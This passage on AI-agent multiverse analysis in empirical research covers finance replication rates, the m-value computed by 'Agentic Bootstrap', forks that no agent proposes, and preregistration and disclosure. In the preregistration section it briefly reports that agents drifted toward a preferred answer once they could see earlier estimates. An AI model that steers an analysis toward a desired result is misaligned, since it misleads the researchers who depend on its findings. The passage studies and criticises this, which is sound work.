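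*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* applied a similar procedure to 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, events such as a new state law that affect some firms and not others. The procedure produced 62,409 specifications. On average, 68% had the published sign, and 25% supported the published claim, meaning they had both that sign and *p* < 0.10. Support was low partly because the agents reconstructed the data imperfectly, reproducing only 42% of the main estimates. Among the claims they did reproduce, average support was 41%.

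The finance results also show why ordinary robustness checks, which typically change one choice at a time, can be too reassuring. Reproduced claims held in 81% of cases under the paper's own specification, 64% with one choice changed, and 47% with three or more changed. The treatment of outliers moved support by an average of seven percentage points, compared with 18 for the estimation method and 17 for the definition of the outcome. Leaving outliers alone, a common default among AI analysts, may do less harm than always using the same estimation method, at least in this literature.

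### The m-value

Miao and colleagues start from sampled analyses and ask how unusual a reported result is among them. A *p*-value holds the analysis fixed and imagines new data: if there were no effect, how often would this analysis give a result at least this extreme? Their *m-value*, short for multiverse value, holds the data fixed and imagines other analyses. For a reported result $t_0$, it is

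$$m(t_0) = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}$$

where *T* is the result of an analysis path drawn at random from a stated collection of acceptable paths. A result at the median has an *m*-value of about 1, and a result in the outermost 5% of the collection, counting both ends, has one below 0.05. If researchers drew their analyses at random from the same collection, 5% of their results would have *m* < 0.05.

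To build the collection, the researchers use a procedure they call *Agentic Bootstrap*. For the question of immigration and welfare support, it worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote three personas: one favorable to immigration, one opposed and one neutral.
2. Twenty agents with each persona fitted about 100 statistical models apiece and logged all of them, for a total of roughly 6,000.
3. AI reviewers removed the models with major errors, which left 4,392.
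4. The researchers located each human result among these 4,392 and doubled the share in the smaller tail.

The whole collection cost about $100. One human analysis had an estimate 12.2 standard errors below zero, so its *p*-value was nearly zero. Its *m*-value was 0.03, which means about 66 of the 4,392 agent models gave a result at least as negative. Of 897 specifications from 42 human teams, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' distribution and 1.8% in the most extreme 1%.

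Miao and colleagues interpret this excess as consistent with substantial selective reporting. But it would also appear if human teams used a wider range of methods than the agents. If both sets of results followed bell curves with the same center, and the human spread were 31% wider, 13.5% of human results would fall beyond the agents' 5% limits without any selective reporting. About 5% would also fall beyond the 1% limits, more than the observed 1.8%, so this cannot be the exact explanation. Each team also contributed about 21 of the 897 specifications, so the specifications are not independent, and a few teams with unusual methods could account for the whole excess.

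The *m*-value measures how far an analysis is from what the agents usually do, so a small one is not evidence of a mistake either. In the simulated hospital mergers, an analysis that correctly allowed for delayed price increases could have looked extreme among the AI analyses, while one that made the common mistake of leaving them out would have looked typical.

### Forks that no agent proposes

Neither method can test an option that no agent uses or lists, and the output contains no sign of what is missing. The pilot agents, for example, never used the relative-change model that was popular among human teams. A multiverse built from their 150 analyses would not have varied the trend model, so its results would have looked more robust than they were.

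A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the survival rate in a grid is *S*, and the list omitted one fork with two options, so that every specification in the grid takes the same one. The survival rate in the full grid is then the average of *S* and the unknown rate in the missing half, so it lies between

$$\frac{S}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1+S}{2}$$

For a rate of 78%, the range is 39% to 89%. If three such forks are missing, the grid contains an eighth of the specifications, and the range is 10% to 97%.

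Using models from several vendors is the easiest remedy. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same overall verdict as the Claude models on six of the ten management papers. They disagreed about the significance test on three others and about the forks on Paper I. For Paper I, the Claude agents found that the treated and comparison groups were already on different trends, so they added a control for this to every specification, and 10% survived. GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed this control, and 46% of its specifications survived. Neither grid varied the control, so researchers could see this choice only by comparing the two grids. The grids also differed in other ways, so the control may not explain the whole gap.

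In the cases Gao and Xiao observed, a missing fork made a conclusion look more robust, and they recommend combining several models' lists. How much a second vendor's model usually adds is still unclear. The two vendors' models agreed on 66% of 334 matched options, but this comparison excluded the options that only one vendor's models had proposed, which are the ones that would widen the grid.

Using models from several vendors can widen the list only where the models differ. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their collection with OpenAI's Codex, the *m*-values had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the originals. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the choice of model, but it would also happen if both models overlooked the same methods. Shared omissions are more likely because the prompt gave both models the same seven kinds of choice to vary.

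People can suggest analysis choices that no model proposes. In the immigration study, about 80% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents had also used, so the other 20% could have added types that the agents missed. Researchers can find such options in past many-analyst studies or ask a few specialists to list some, which takes far less work than full analyses. Human suggestions also need checking. For example, the relative-change model would have added both variety and a known bias to the finance pilot.

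A validation agent can also remove human options that belong in the grid. In the study of 324 finance papers, the agent excluded at least one of the authors' choices for 259 papers. When other agents reran the grids with those choices restored, average support for the directional claims rose only from 23% to 26%, so the exclusions explain little of the low support. Restoring the authors' options is still an easy check that any such study could include.

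A list of forks built from code, as in ForkSCOPE, includes choices that a preset list misses, but only if some analyst made them. Applying this method to one model's scripts shows how narrow the model's choices are but adds no new options. The method adds variety only when the collection includes scripts from other models or from people. Adding 19 human scripts to the soccer collection changed the list only slightly, though 19 scripts are too few to show how much human analysts would contribute.

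### Preregistration, disclosure and fixed instructions

*Preregistration* means committing to an analysis before seeing the results. Both multiverse studies do something similar by fixing the grid and the significance test before estimating any alternative, although the agents already know the published result. Committing in advance protects against the drift toward a preferred answer that Miao and colleagues saw once their agents could react to earlier estimates. But it does not add variety. If GPT-5.2 had registered a plan before each of its 158 runs on the finance task, it would presumably have registered the same trend model every time. The registered plans would at least show that uniformity before anyone mistook the runs for independent evidence.

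Cheap agents also make preregistration easier to evade. In the immigration experiment, fitting 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Anyone with access to the data could run several such searches in private and then register the analysis that gave the most favorable result. A registered plan is therefore much more convincing when the data do not exist yet or the researcher has no access to them.

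Disclosure also exposes choices without widening them. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should publish their exact prompts along with code and data, since a prompt's wording can influence the verdict. Readers can then check whether the instructions favored a result and rerun the analysis with different wording. But the prompt for one reported run does not show how many other runs the researcher discarded, so a useful disclosure would also include the number of runs and all their results.

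Gao and Xiao suggest that authors also list the alternatives they considered and explain why they rejected them. Few papers do this now. For each finance paper, an agent picked the four to six choices that most threatened the paper's claim. The papers did not mention 42% of these choices and gave a supported reason or check for only 7%. A different model judged a sample of the same choices and found that 34% were not mentioned, instead of 42%. If referees want every check to succeed, stricter expectations could also lead authors to report only the checks that do.

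Specifying analysis choices in the instructions reduces variety. Bertran and colleagues suggest stating the control variables, the rule for outliers or the method for standard errors in advance, which may bring the results of different runs closer together. This is useful when the researcher has a good reason for each choice. Otherwise, the results agree only because the instructions imposed the same choices on every run. Even then, the instructions make those choices explicit, so a reader can object to them.

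Researchers can also add variety by giving different runs different instructions. A researcher studying market efficiency could tell half of the agents to use autocorrelation and the other half to use the variance ratio, and could divide each half again between trend regression and logarithmic changes. Opus 4.6 never chose autocorrelation on its own, but with these instructions it would use it in half of its runs. Covering every combination of four two-way choices takes 16 sets of instructions, so a few runs of each set would cost less than the 150-agent pilot. The researcher could compare results across sets to measure the effect of the listed choices, and compare runs with identical instructions to see how much still depends on unlisted ones.
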